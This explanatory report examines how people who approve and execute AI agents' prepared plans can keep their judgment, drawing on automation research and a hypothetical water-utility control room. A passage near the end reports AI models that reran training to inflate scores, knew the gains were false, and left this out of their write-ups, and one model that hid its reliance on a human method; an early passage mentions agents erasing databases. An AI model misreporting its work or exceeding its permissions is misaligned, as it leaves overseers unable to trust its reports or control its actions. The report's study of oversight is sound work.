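# Keeping Human Decision-Makers Competent When AI Prepares the Decisions They Carry Out

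## What the person still does when AI prepares the decision

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. In one form of oversight, AI agents prepare a decision, and a person then approves it and carries it out. AI agents are programs that plan a task and work through it in many steps using other software. They collect the data, choose a plan, produce whatever the plan needs (commands, documents, code) and write a justification. In this report, a *package* is the plan, materials and justification together; the *decider* is the person who must approve and execute it; and *reserved execution* is the rule that only a person may execute, regardless of who or what prepared the package.

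Agents act quickly, and some of their mistakes are permanent. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) mention deleted files and an agent that erased databases. Reserved execution is attractive because it gives a person the chance to stop a harmful plan before it is carried out. But that person may no longer judge the plan, a problem that psychologists who studied control rooms and cockpits worried about decades before agents existed.

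In an invented example, a water company's staff run a network of pumps, valves and reservoirs from one control room. AI agents watch the readings and prepare every change to the network as a package for the duty engineer. The engineer receives 30 packages in an eight-hour shift, and only the engineer may execute them. One package might propose shutting a pumping station tonight for maintenance and feeding a district from a second reservoir. It would contain the steps, the commands for the control system and a page explaining why the pressure will hold. One package in 100 has a serious fault, such as a plan that relies on an open valve when a repair crew closed it that morning and forgot to log the change.

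An engineer who handles 30 packages in an eight-hour shift has at most 16 minutes for each. Serious faults occur about once every three shifts, and if they occur randomly, roughly 74% of shifts have none. An engineer who approved every package without reading it would be right 99% of the time, but would also carry out about 60 seriously faulty plans over 200 shifts.

### The act, the authority and the judgment

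The engineer may perform a physical act, provide legal authority or make an independent judgment, and can easily do the first two without the third.

The person still performs the physical act, the click that moves the valve. If the agents hold no credentials for the control system, they cannot open a valve by mistake, however bad their reasoning. But this protection is the same whether the engineer is bored or alert, and it does not protect against a faulty package that looks reasonable on the screen.

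Legal authority means that the engineer can commit the company and will answer for the outcome. For a water company, the most relevant official text on this is probably *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, non-binding guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner bodies. "Operational technology" is the equipment that controls physical plant. The US National Security Agency, one of the seven partners, announced the guidance on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025). The agencies hold humans responsible for physical safety and advise strongly against leaving safety decisions to language models. Where AI only makes recommendations, they suggest putting these through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes, which comes close to reserved execution.

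*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the European Union's AI Act as requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to spot anomalies, stay alert to their own over-reliance, interpret the output, and override or reverse it. Naming a responsible person is therefore not enough, and that person's signature is poor evidence that they can do any of these things.

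Independent judgment means the engineer has a view, based on something besides the package, on whether this plan suits this network tonight. For 99 packages in 100, no one can tell from the company's log whether the engineer would have refused if the plan had been wrong, because an approval after ten minutes of hard thought produces much the same entry as an approval by reflex.

The argument for keeping the person's judgment is that plans assume tidier conditions than people meet when they carry them out. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) call the planned work "work-as-imagined" and the actual work "work-as-done", and they argue that systems mostly function because people vary what they do to fill the gap between them. Their paper is conceptual and offers cases but no measurements. Still, the closed valve is an example of this gap. The crew knows about it, and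 the engineer might too, from a chat at shift change or a pressure reading that looks slightly off, but the agents have only the log.

### At the end of the chain

Researchers usually describe how people and machines divide a task using the four stages in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). A machine can take over work in gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The *degree of automation* is how much of the task the machine does across all four stages. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) explain in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that the degree of automation rises when the machine does more within a stage or moves on to a later one. An alarm that names the fault is more automated than one that only sounds, and a system that also recommends a response is more automated still.

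At the water company, the agents do all of the first three stages and most of the fourth, since they also write the commands. The engineer only makes the final click. This is an odd way to divide the work, because that click matters most for the consequences but needs the least knowledge of the network. Experiments on dividing the work give reasons to split it at a different point.

This role causes problems that develop at very different speeds. Within a shift, the engineer may lose *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An engineer who has not gathered the readings or compared the options starts each package with less of it. At the moment of decision, the danger is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without properly weighing the other evidence. Carrying out a faulty package for that reason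 is a *commission error*. Experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest that such an error can happen in three ways: the person leaves some of the other evidence unchecked, sees contrary evidence but follows the machine's advice anyway, or looks at the contrary evidence without taking it in. An engineer who opened the pressure graph and explained away the dip probably needs different help from one who never opened it.

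*Skill decay*, the loss of a learned skill through lack of use, happens over months or years. Researchers have measured it in some occupations but not in others. An engineer who has lost track of the network's current state can catch up before the shift ends, but relearning how to plan a shutdown takes much longer.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) connects these losses. She was writing about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She describes a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable, automates everything that can be automated, and leaves the operator the rest. The operator's remaining jobs are usually to watch the automatic system and to take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation removes what a person needs to do either job.

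People lose knowledge first, because they can retrieve things efficiently from long-term memory only if they use them often. Bainbridge's example is a subject someone passed in a school exam and has ignored ever since. People also develop working knowledge of a plant only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on what worked, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She reports a related concern that the automated plants of her day, which former manual operators monitored, may have been relying on skills that later operators would never acquire. If the water company's first duty engineers used to plan valve operations themselves, a good record in the first year is weak evidence of how well engineers will do in the tenth.

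An experienced operator also keeps a picture of the plant in his head. It consists of predictions and decisions he has already made about the process and can use later, rather than raw readings. The picture takes time to form, which is why manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. Anyone who has to act quickly without it acts on minimum information. An engineer who opens the seventeenth package without first building such a picture has mostly the one that the agents supplied.

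The person is also expected to check the computer's decisions, but Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". If someone can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, considering more dimensions and applying the criteria more exactly. So nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and the operator can only judge at a more general level whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for this work, it is unclear on what grounds the operator should overrule it.

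Having the computer instruct the operator instead does not help. Someone who only follows instructions is acting as a "transducer", a device that converts one kind of signal into another, and Bainbridge remarks that the computer could equally well drive a more reliable one. People following advice also react more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than people who worked out the sequence for themselves, and they get no practice in thinking. This passage is the closest in the paper to reserved execution, because a decider who only executes packages is also a transducer in Bainbridge's sense.

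The points about memory and practice seem to apply as fully to packages as to boilers. The "impossible task" applies less well, because Bainbridge had in mind a computer adjusting a process from moment to moment, whereas a package doesn't change while the engineer reads it. Checking a plan can also be far easier than making one. The engineer can find out whether the valve is open with one phone call, however sophisticated the optimisation behind the plan. Other faults can't be checked this way, such as when a plan is safe on paper but worse than an alternative the agents rejected.

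Bainbridge's partial solution was that if an operator must monitor the details of the computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. But she also cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which performance was worse with computer help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well. The company bought the agents to save labour, but they might save rather little if an engineer really judged all 30 packages.

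Bainbridge's argument rests on scattered studies and a good deal of common sense, but some later accidents fit it closely. *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, compares her predictions with accident reports. Its author, Strauch, had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents. The case most relevant to a water company is an oil pipeline that ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. Alarms reached the control room in Edmonton, Canada, almost at once, but for more than 17 hours the operators attributed them to column separation, a break in the flow that forms as a pipeline rises and falls with the land. The response to column separation is to increase the pressure, so they ran the pumps twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total, and forced more oil out through the rupture. Over 800,000 gallons spilled.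 The operators had called in supervisors, who agreed with the wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge had warned that a supervisor who does not keep up the relevant knowledge cannot take over either.

Strauch's other example relevant to the decision-maker is a cruise ship accident in which an officer inherited other people's decisions without the information behind them. The captain and staff captain entered unsuitable settings into an automatic navigation system, then handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. When the ship began to swing, the second mate took manual control, as crews learn to do. He didn't know about the settings and made the swings worse, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured.

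Strauch chose these accidents because they fit the mechanism. They show that it is real, but not how often operators of automated plants take over successfully, because successful takeovers don't lead to accident reports.

### The claim about AI agents

Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at the AI company Hugging Face, and Samir Passi at the research institute Data & Society. Their version of the argument is that "oversight degrades the overseer." Reliable oversight needs attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the field, and extended use of AI wears these down. They therefore argue that the way companies now build and deploy agents helps to destroy the oversight those companies say they depend on. Their position paper presents no new data, so its strength depends on the evidence they cite, which is uneven.

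The measured evidence comes from related activities. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported a risk of deskilling in an observational study of endoscopists who had worked with AI in colonoscopy. Endsley and Kiris (1995) ran experiments, long before language models, on how people perform after automation has taken them out of the loop. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity during essay writing and found weaker connectivity in people who used a language model. This last study offers the weakest support, because lower connectivity while a machine helps with an essay is different from a lost ability to spot a bad plan. Mitchell and colleagues call the finding initial evidence. None of the three studies tested whether people could still catch a faulty plan after months of approving agents' plans.

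The paper relies on self-reports to describe what overseeing AI feels like: a blog post by Michael Taggart, who found reviewing a coding agent's work "stultifying", an anonymous Reddit post, and an essay by a doctor, Benn Gooch, on why he gave up AI scribes. These are worth reading as testimony, but they cannot show how common the experience is or whether anybody's skill changed.

The interviews that Dhanorkar and colleagues conducted in July and August 2025 are more systematic, though they too record what people say about themselves. (Passi is an author of both papers.) The 17 developers were experienced users of coding agents, and 12 of them worked at the researchers' own company. They described growing distant from code they had to review but had not written. One spent "quite a bit of time" on a change as small as a font size. Several judged an agent's output by the quality of its plan,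 assuming the agent had followed it. Others stayed close to the code, including one who read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on someone knowing exactly how it worked. The distance therefore seems to vary with the task and with whether anyone will later ask the reviewer hard questions about the code.

Another part of the thesis is a feedback loop that is plausible but that nobody has measured. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' approval. If tired decision-makers approve whatever packages read smoothly, and the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will favour such packages, which will weaken the next decision-maker's scrutiny further.

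The slogan also combines two claims, that heavy use of AI weakens skills and that overseeing AI does. The evidence is better for the first claim, but the second matters more for reserved execution. An engineer who plans some network changes by hand and approves packages the rest of the time might lose very little skill.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will simply adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts on the user's authority and the user has to follow a many-step plan as it runs. This reply is somewhat weaker under reserved execution, where nothing runs until the decider starts it.

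Mitchell and colleagues disagree more directly with the security agencies. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, but they also list among the benefits of keeping a human in the loop that oversight "maintains human training". Mitchell and colleagues say nearly the reverse, and neither side has data. Bainbridge's account suggests how both could be right. She notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience of controlling and thinking about the process in their normal work, while operators who carry out instructions get none. At the water company, then, much depends on whether the engineer spends those 16 minutes working out what the shutdown will do to pressure in the district or reading an explanation that the pressure will be fine.

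## Choosing which steps the person keeps

Carrying out an action by hand keeps a person practised at it but, on present evidence, does much less to help them notice when the action is wrong. If the water company insists that engineers move the valves themselves, they will probably remain able to do so, but the company can't assume they will also spot a bad shutdown plan. The best evidence comes from experiments that gave people the same task and varied which steps a machine took over. These experiments also give some idea of which other steps an organisation could return to the decision-maker, and what it would give up by doing so.

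### Who carries out the plan

The first of two experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2012 comes close to reserved execution. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system automatically controlled oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity until something broke, such as a leaking or jammed valve. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair from a menu, and keep the affected part of the system stable by hand during the 60-second repair.

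The researchers split the students into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. In the *diagnosis group*, a machine named the fault and the students did everything else. In the *plan group*, the machine also listed the right actions, which the students carried out by hand. In the *approval group*, the machine showed its diagnosis and plan, then carried out every step itself once the student confirmed them.

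The water company's engineer only makes the final click, which puts them in the same position as the approval group. If they had to enter every valve movement themselves, they would be in the plan group's position.

Each student worked through five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked unaided in the first and last blocks, and the three aided groups used their machine in the middle three. The machine diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then, at the end of the fourth block, got one wrong. The researchers had told these students that the machine was not perfect and to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

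| Group | What the student did | Got the critical fault wrong | Unaided control of the system, last block against first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | Everything | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | Better, through practice |
| Diagnosis | Planned and carried out the response | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | Better |
| Plan | Carried out the machine's plan | 7 of 14 (50%) | Better |
| Approval | Confirmed the machine's plan | 5 of 14 (35.7%) | Slightly worse |

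When the machine was right, aided students diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for unaided students in the same blocks. On the fault that the machine got wrong, 13 of the 14 unaided students found the true cause, while 18 of the 42 aided students ordered the wrong repair.

The plan group made slightly more of these errors than the approval group, when it should have made fewer if carrying out the plan by hand protected judgment. The difference is only two students, and groups of 14 are too small to rule out a real effect in either direction. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 22 percentage points fewer errors with execution by hand to 51 points more. The experiment does clearly show a large gap between students with an aid and students without one, which execution by hand did not close.

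One likely reason is that a student who carries out a repair has already accepted the diagnosis, so the manual work comes after the moment when the error was easiest to see. Of the 18 students who followed the machine, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so lack of access to the evidence was not the main problem. Students who caught the error slowed down on each reading once the readings stopped fitting the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace.

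Handing over execution changed how students checked. The approval group ordered the correct repair after 20.9 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two aided groups, although all three got the same help with the diagnosis. For the most complex faults, where a full check meant trying a control and watching the result, the approval group also skipped more of the check. Manzey and colleagues point out that these students never had to operate the controls after ordering a repair, and the habit of not using them seems to have carried over to checking. Skipping checks did the students no visible harm on this one wrong diagnosis, but a company might not want to rely on that for years.

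Carrying out the actions by hand helped students when the researchers switched the machines off. The researchers judged control of the system by how long the oxygen level stayed outside its target range during a fault. The diagnosis and plan groups did considerably better in the last block than in the first, while the approval group did slightly worse. The researchers call this evidence weak, and they got a significant result by combining the two groups that had worked by hand. No group lost skill at diagnosis, perhaps because the students had kept practising it. On average, they opened more than 90% of the readings they needed to check the machine.

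All this happened within a couple of hours. The researchers warn that the loss of manual skill might be larger over months and years in a real job. Losses in diagnosis might appear over that time too, especially if people stop checking.

### Acting, approving and watching

Some other experiments do suggest that people notice more when they have to act. *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) describes a simulated submarine task in which people tracked other vessels, classified them and marked where each would come closest. A machine recommended classifications to some participants and made them for others, while a third group had no help. When the machine got some classifications wrong late in the task, participants whose machine made the classifications were less likely to notice than those whose machine only recommended them. Yet they were as good as the unaided group at doing the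 task by hand afterwards, and their situation awareness was no worse. This is nearly the reverse of the life-support result, where handing over execution somewhat reduced handling skill and had no clear effect on error detection.

The two results may be compatible, because the machines seem to have differed in whether they needed a person's confirmation to act. In the life-support experiment, nothing happened until the student confirmed the plan, so the approval group and the plan group both had to commit themselves. The submarine machine produced perfect performance "by default", which suggests that it went ahead without waiting for anyone. If so, the submarine experiment compared people who had to act with people who could just watch.

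*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared acting with watching among 204 students in simulated air traffic control. For half of them, the machine moved aircraft out of each other's way by itself. For the others, it highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to judge whether they would come too close and, if so, move one. Both machines missed the same six of 30 conflicts. Students whose machine moved the aircraft took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the missed conflicts, but fixed about as many as the other students. The students who judged for themselves raised more false alarms.

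The other study, *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), tested an arrangement that looks very much like reserved execution. A computer located and identified the target, and the pilot kept control of the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation, and the paper therefore recommends that pilots keep the final release. Faster responses are a benefit, but responding quickly is different from noticing that the computer has identified the wrong target.

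These experiments support having a person act somewhere in the chain, but they offer little evidence that carrying out a plan by hand is better for judgment than approving it.

How approval works may also affect how carefully people check. Manzey and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Lorenz and others (2002) with essentially the same life-support task. There, the most automated machine announced what it would do and did it after a fixed interval unless the person vetoed it. People with this machine spent more time checking the diagnosis and did better when the machine broke down completely. Confirming quickly would not have saved them time, since the machine waited anyway. Differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret, but it suggests that people check less when approving quickly gets the job done sooner.

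*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the most direct test with language-model agents. In the study, 248 people used an agent that wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation, for jobs such as paying off a credit card or booking flights. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, control each action as it came up (by approving, correcting or replacing it), do both, or do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so its error rate is no guide to current agents. The participants' behaviour is more useful. They could improve the results by repairing imperfect plans and fixing mistakes during execution, but being involved did not make them better at telling whether a result was right.

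The researchers had expected the opposite, that editing a plan would be like debugging and make people more critical. They suggest the result arose because the agent's plans looked plausible even when they were wrong. Involvement also increased participants' mental load, lowered their confidence, and in some tasks made the plan worse. Current agents make fewer mistakes, but the plans that contain them probably look at least as plausible.

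### The trade-off between routine work and failures

The life-support experiment shows a more general pattern. The machine that did the most gave the best results while it worked, but left people worst off in one respect when it stopped. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, from the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a navigation aid for surgeons. A surgeon with a more automated aid should work faster and more accurately than one with a simpler aid as long as the aid is right, but do worse when it is wrong.

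Their main evidence is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones, which they had published in 2014 with a slightly different team. It covers 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, first from least to most automated and then by how well people did, treating conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then used Kendall's tau, a coefficient that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order), to measure how well the two rankings agreed.

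The average coefficient was +.51 for routine performance (16 experiments) and −.34 for *return-to-manual performance* (nine experiments), which is how well a person does the task unaided after a period of machine help. More automation also went with somewhat lower workload (−.24) and poorer situation awareness (−.29), though both results were near the threshold for statistical significance. Most participants were students.

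The trade-off seems real, at least in laboratories, but the evidence is stronger for the benefit than for the drawback. Performance after a return to manual control got worse with more automation in only five of the nine experiments that measured it.

The meta-analysis also claims, more specifically, that the danger lies at the point where a machine goes from analysing information to choosing the action. This would be very useful to a designer if it were right. In the six experiments that compared conditions on either side of that point, the average coefficient for return-to-manual performance was −.90. A company might conclude that agents can safely diagnose problems but should never recommend actions.

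That figure rests on only two of the six experiments, because the other four did not measure return-to-manual performance. The two were the life-support experiment and an earlier one by the same three researchers, with coefficients of −.82 and −1, which average about −.91.

Nor can the coefficient show where the harm begins. With the usual correction for ties, Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the square root of the product of two counts: pairs not tied on automation and pairs not tied on performance. The three aided life-support groups form three pairs. The diagnosis and plan groups tied, and both did better than the approval group, so two pairs are in opposite orders and none agree:

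τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −.82

Suppose the drop had come one step earlier, so that the diagnosis group did well and the plan and approval groups did equally badly. Two pairs would again be in opposite orders and one would be tied, so the coefficient would still be −.82. It is therefore the same whether performance drops when the machine starts choosing or, as in the actual data, when it starts executing.

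The coefficient of −.71 for situation awareness in the life-support experiment probably reflects the harm of having any aid, rather than extra harm from a more automated one. The team counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness, and the formula gives −.71 if the unaided group did best and the three aided groups tied.

Experiments on wrong advice support the border better than experiments on complete breakdowns do. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display showing where the ice was, and nine had a display showing what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display gave commands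 or the icing condition was unfamiliar. Manzey and colleagues add that pilots followed the wrong advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that something didn't fit. They also cite a command-and-control experiment by Rovira and others (2007), in which wrong advice did the most damage when the machine recommended a single best decision.

Leaving the choice to the person helped these pilots but not the life-support students, possibly because a pilot who has to choose a response has another reason to check how the aircraft feels. In the life-support task, the repair followed almost automatically from the diagnosis, so a student who had accepted the wrong diagnosis had little left to decide. If this is right, leaving a choice to the person helps only when making it requires evidence that the machine's mistake has not distorted.

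Most of the evidence on what happens when automation fails is about the implementation step. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and tested ten ways of sharing these steps between a person and a computer. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen, and they needed a strategy because there were too many boxes to eliminate them all. Automating implementation helped the students most while the computer worked, but taking implementation away from them made it harder for them to recover when the computer failed.

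*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) reports that students in the same experiment recovered worst when they could line up boxes in advance for the computer to process. The researchers think these students were concentrating on future boxes and lost track of what was happening at that moment. Students who dealt with boxes one at a time recovered better.

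Other results from the experiment suggest that keeping more steps does not always keep people more aware. Students understood the state of the task better when they did not have to select the strategy alone, probably because they had less to do. They also performed worse when they generated options with the computer than when either did it alone. Clicking on boxes is very different from planning a pumping-station shutdown, so these results are suggestive at best.

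Endsley and Kiris (1995), as summarised by Manzey and colleagues, found in an experiment that people who had used an expert system for a planning task took longer to decide when they had to plan unaided again. The slowdown was greatest when the system had proposed a decision and carried it out once the person agreed, which is uncomfortably close to how the water company works.

### Whether the trade-off holds in real plants

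Almost all of this evidence comes from simplified tasks, and Jamieson and Skraaning argue that it does not carry over to complex work. Their paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* questions why design guidance relies so heavily on a model of doubtful predictive value. They then tested the model in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale power plant simulator, with different degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although the lumberjack model predicts that it should fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

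Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack model, which is about what happens when the software breaks down or gives wrong advice. Their most important objection is that a valve in the plant did not close, while the procedure system kept working. Software that works properly might well make operators better at handling a stuck valve.

Wickens and colleagues also objected to how the experiment measured awareness. Crews rated how important various plant readings were, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so nobody could compare it with performance when something went wrong. With eight crews in each counterbalanced condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a difference. Operators' answers about feeling out of the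 loop did fit the model, and Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave those answers too little weight.

Both sides had published positions to defend, and the reply does not show that the trade-off exists in real control rooms. It calls the question open and admits that its authors' own meta-analysis had few expert participants. But its first objection seems right, and it matters a great deal for reserved execution. If a pump trips at the water company while the agents are working normally, the nuclear experiment gives some reason to expect that a trained engineer will cope, perhaps better than without the agents. It gives no such reason for the package that relies on a closed valve, because there the advice itself is wrong.

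More recent experiments have not settled the matter. Griffiths and colleagues found slower recovery with more automation but only a non-significant trend towards lower workload, and they also call for studies with experts in realistic settings. The submarine experiment found that people were worse at noticing errors, but it found no loss of situation awareness or manual skill. A designer can reasonably expect people to do worse in some respect when a machine does more, but it is much harder to predict in which respect, or by how much.

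### What the water company could give back

Giving all of the agents' work back to the engineer would usually cause more mistakes than it prevented, judging roughly from the life-support figures. In 200 shifts the company handles 6,000 packages, 60 of them seriously faulty. If aided engineers made errors at the students' rates, they would carry out about 26 of the 60 faulty packages (43%) and handle the rest correctly. If they worked alone and erred 9% of the time, they would make about 540 mistakes.

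On these figures, a faulty package would have to do about 21 times as much damage as an ordinary human mistake before it made sense to work without the agents altogether. That may be true of changes that could cut off a hospital or contaminate the supply, but it surely isn't true of most valve operations. The comparison assumes that experienced engineers would match students who had just seen their machine fail for the first time, which is unlikely, and it ignores any loss of skill over the years.

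The company could instead return some steps to the engineer for some packages, choosing them by the kind of fault it wants to catch. The closed valve is a failure of information because it was never recorded in the log. An engineer who chooses between three plans built on that log will not find it, and neither will one who types in the commands, but calling the repair crew before any shutdown would reveal it. This keeps a small part of information-gathering with the person, and it takes a few minutes per package and some patience from the crew. If the engineer has to call about all 30 packages, the call may become a formality, so it makes more sense to require it where people in the field are likely to know something that the agents don't.

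Keeping diagnosis would mean the engineer looks at pressures and flows and decides what state the network is in, without relying on the agents' account. Aided life-support students went wrong at this step and unaided students mostly did not, so it is probably the most valuable step to keep for preserving judgment. It is also slow, and an engineer working alone will miss things the agents would have found, so the company might still make the agents' diagnosis available as a second opinion. The order in which the engineer sees the readings and the agents' diagnosis also matters.

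Of the steps that could be returned to the engineer, generating options takes the most time. Suppose the engineer plans three of the 30 changes from scratch and spends 45 minutes on each. That takes two and a quarter hours of an eight-hour shift and leaves just under 13 minutes for each of the other 27 packages, down from 16. But the engineer keeps practising the work needed to recognise a bad plan, or to see that the agents rejected a better one. Given Endsley and Kaber's result on shared generation, the engineer may do better to draft these three plans alone and have the agents criticise them afterwards than to draft them with the agents, though none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

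If 45 minutes is too much, the agents could offer two or three workable plans without recommending one, and the engineer could choose. The icing experiment gives some support for this because wrong information did less harm when the display let pilots decide how to respond. However, the engineer would have more to read, and the box experiment suggests that choosing from a set of options can leave people with a poorer grasp of the overall situation. Offering a choice is most useful when the plans differ in ways the engineer knows something about, such as which district's residents complain first when the pressure drops.

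It is still worth having engineers carry out some packages by hand, because somebody has to run the network if the agents or their link to the control system fail. The life-support experiment suggests that people who have only been approving plans will be worse at this. Entering the commands step by step takes time and introduces typing errors. The company should at least avoid letting engineers approve a stack of packages at the start of a shift and leave them to run. This resembles the queuing in the box experiment, where the students who queued were the slowest to recover.

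The company also has to decide which packages get this treatment. Irreversible changes are obvious candidates, and so are unusual ones, since wrong advice did the most harm to pilots in unfamiliar icing. The company should probably choose packages by type of job instead of asking the agents which ones look doubtful, because the agents showed no doubt about the closed valve.

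## Presenting the decision so that the person judges it first

Leaving the diagnosis to the engineer achieves little if the engineer reads the agents' diagnosis first. A package usually opens with the recommendation and the reasons for it, so the engineer reads the case for tonight's shutdown before looking at the pressures. The engineer then uses the pressures to check the agents' conclusion instead of making an independent diagnosis.

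### What a justification is worth

A convincing justification should reassure the engineer only to the extent that sound plans come with one more often than faulty plans do. Suppose 1% of plans have a serious fault, and the agents write a convincing page for 98% of sound plans and 95% of faulty ones. Reading a convincing page then lowers the chance of a serious fault from 1% to 0.97%. If a phone call to the repair crew would expose nine in ten serious faults, and the crew reports nothing wrong, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

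These figures are invented, but the first two are probably close in practice because the same agents write the plan and the page. If they assumed a valve was open when they wrote the plan, they will assume it when they write the page too. They also choose which facts appear on the page, so they are unlikely to include an odd flow reading that played no part in the plan.

The page may also misdescribe the work behind the plan. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a better way of training language models, then compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable's method did not improve performance.

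Both write-ups reported a larger gain than that. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely, and the transcripts show that both had identified the gain as false. In its reasoning, Fable described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and only for some of the measures. Sol did not mention them in its write-up. Both models also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. Owen and Bye judge that these descriptions weren't directly untrue, so someone checking them sentence by sentence might have found nothing wrong.

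A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, based its method on the human one, which was probably in its training data, and did not disclose this. This was a single scored research task, very different from scheduling pumps, and Owen and Bye can't tell how much of the behaviour was cheating and how much was confusion. But Epoch's researchers had to check each result themselves, and an engineer approving a package can judge it only from what is on the page unless someone supplies more information.

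### What wrong advice does to trained people

Much of the recent evidence on wrong advice comes from studies of doctors, perhaps because researchers can write medical cases with known answers. In Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers randomly chose half the doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

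In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Participants could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. The trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

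Experience seems to protect people only partly from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

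People can also give good advice too little weight. In a study of 227 radiologists, an AI model beat 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, attributes this to doctors discounting the model's output. A screen that only made the engineer suspicious could therefore waste most of the agents' benefit, because the company needs engineers to accept correct packages as well as reject wrong ones.

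### Whether better explanations would be enough

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that engineers would have what they need if agents explained their reasoning properly. They want better tools too, but reply that explanations can be wrong, can anchor the reader's judgment, and depend on the same critical thinking that heavy use of AI wears down.

Experiments support part of this reply. In a randomised study by Jabbour and others, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance, provided that checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A page that names the valve, gives its last inspection date and lists the crew's phone number might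 make checking that easy, but three paragraphs on why the hydraulic model is reliable would not.

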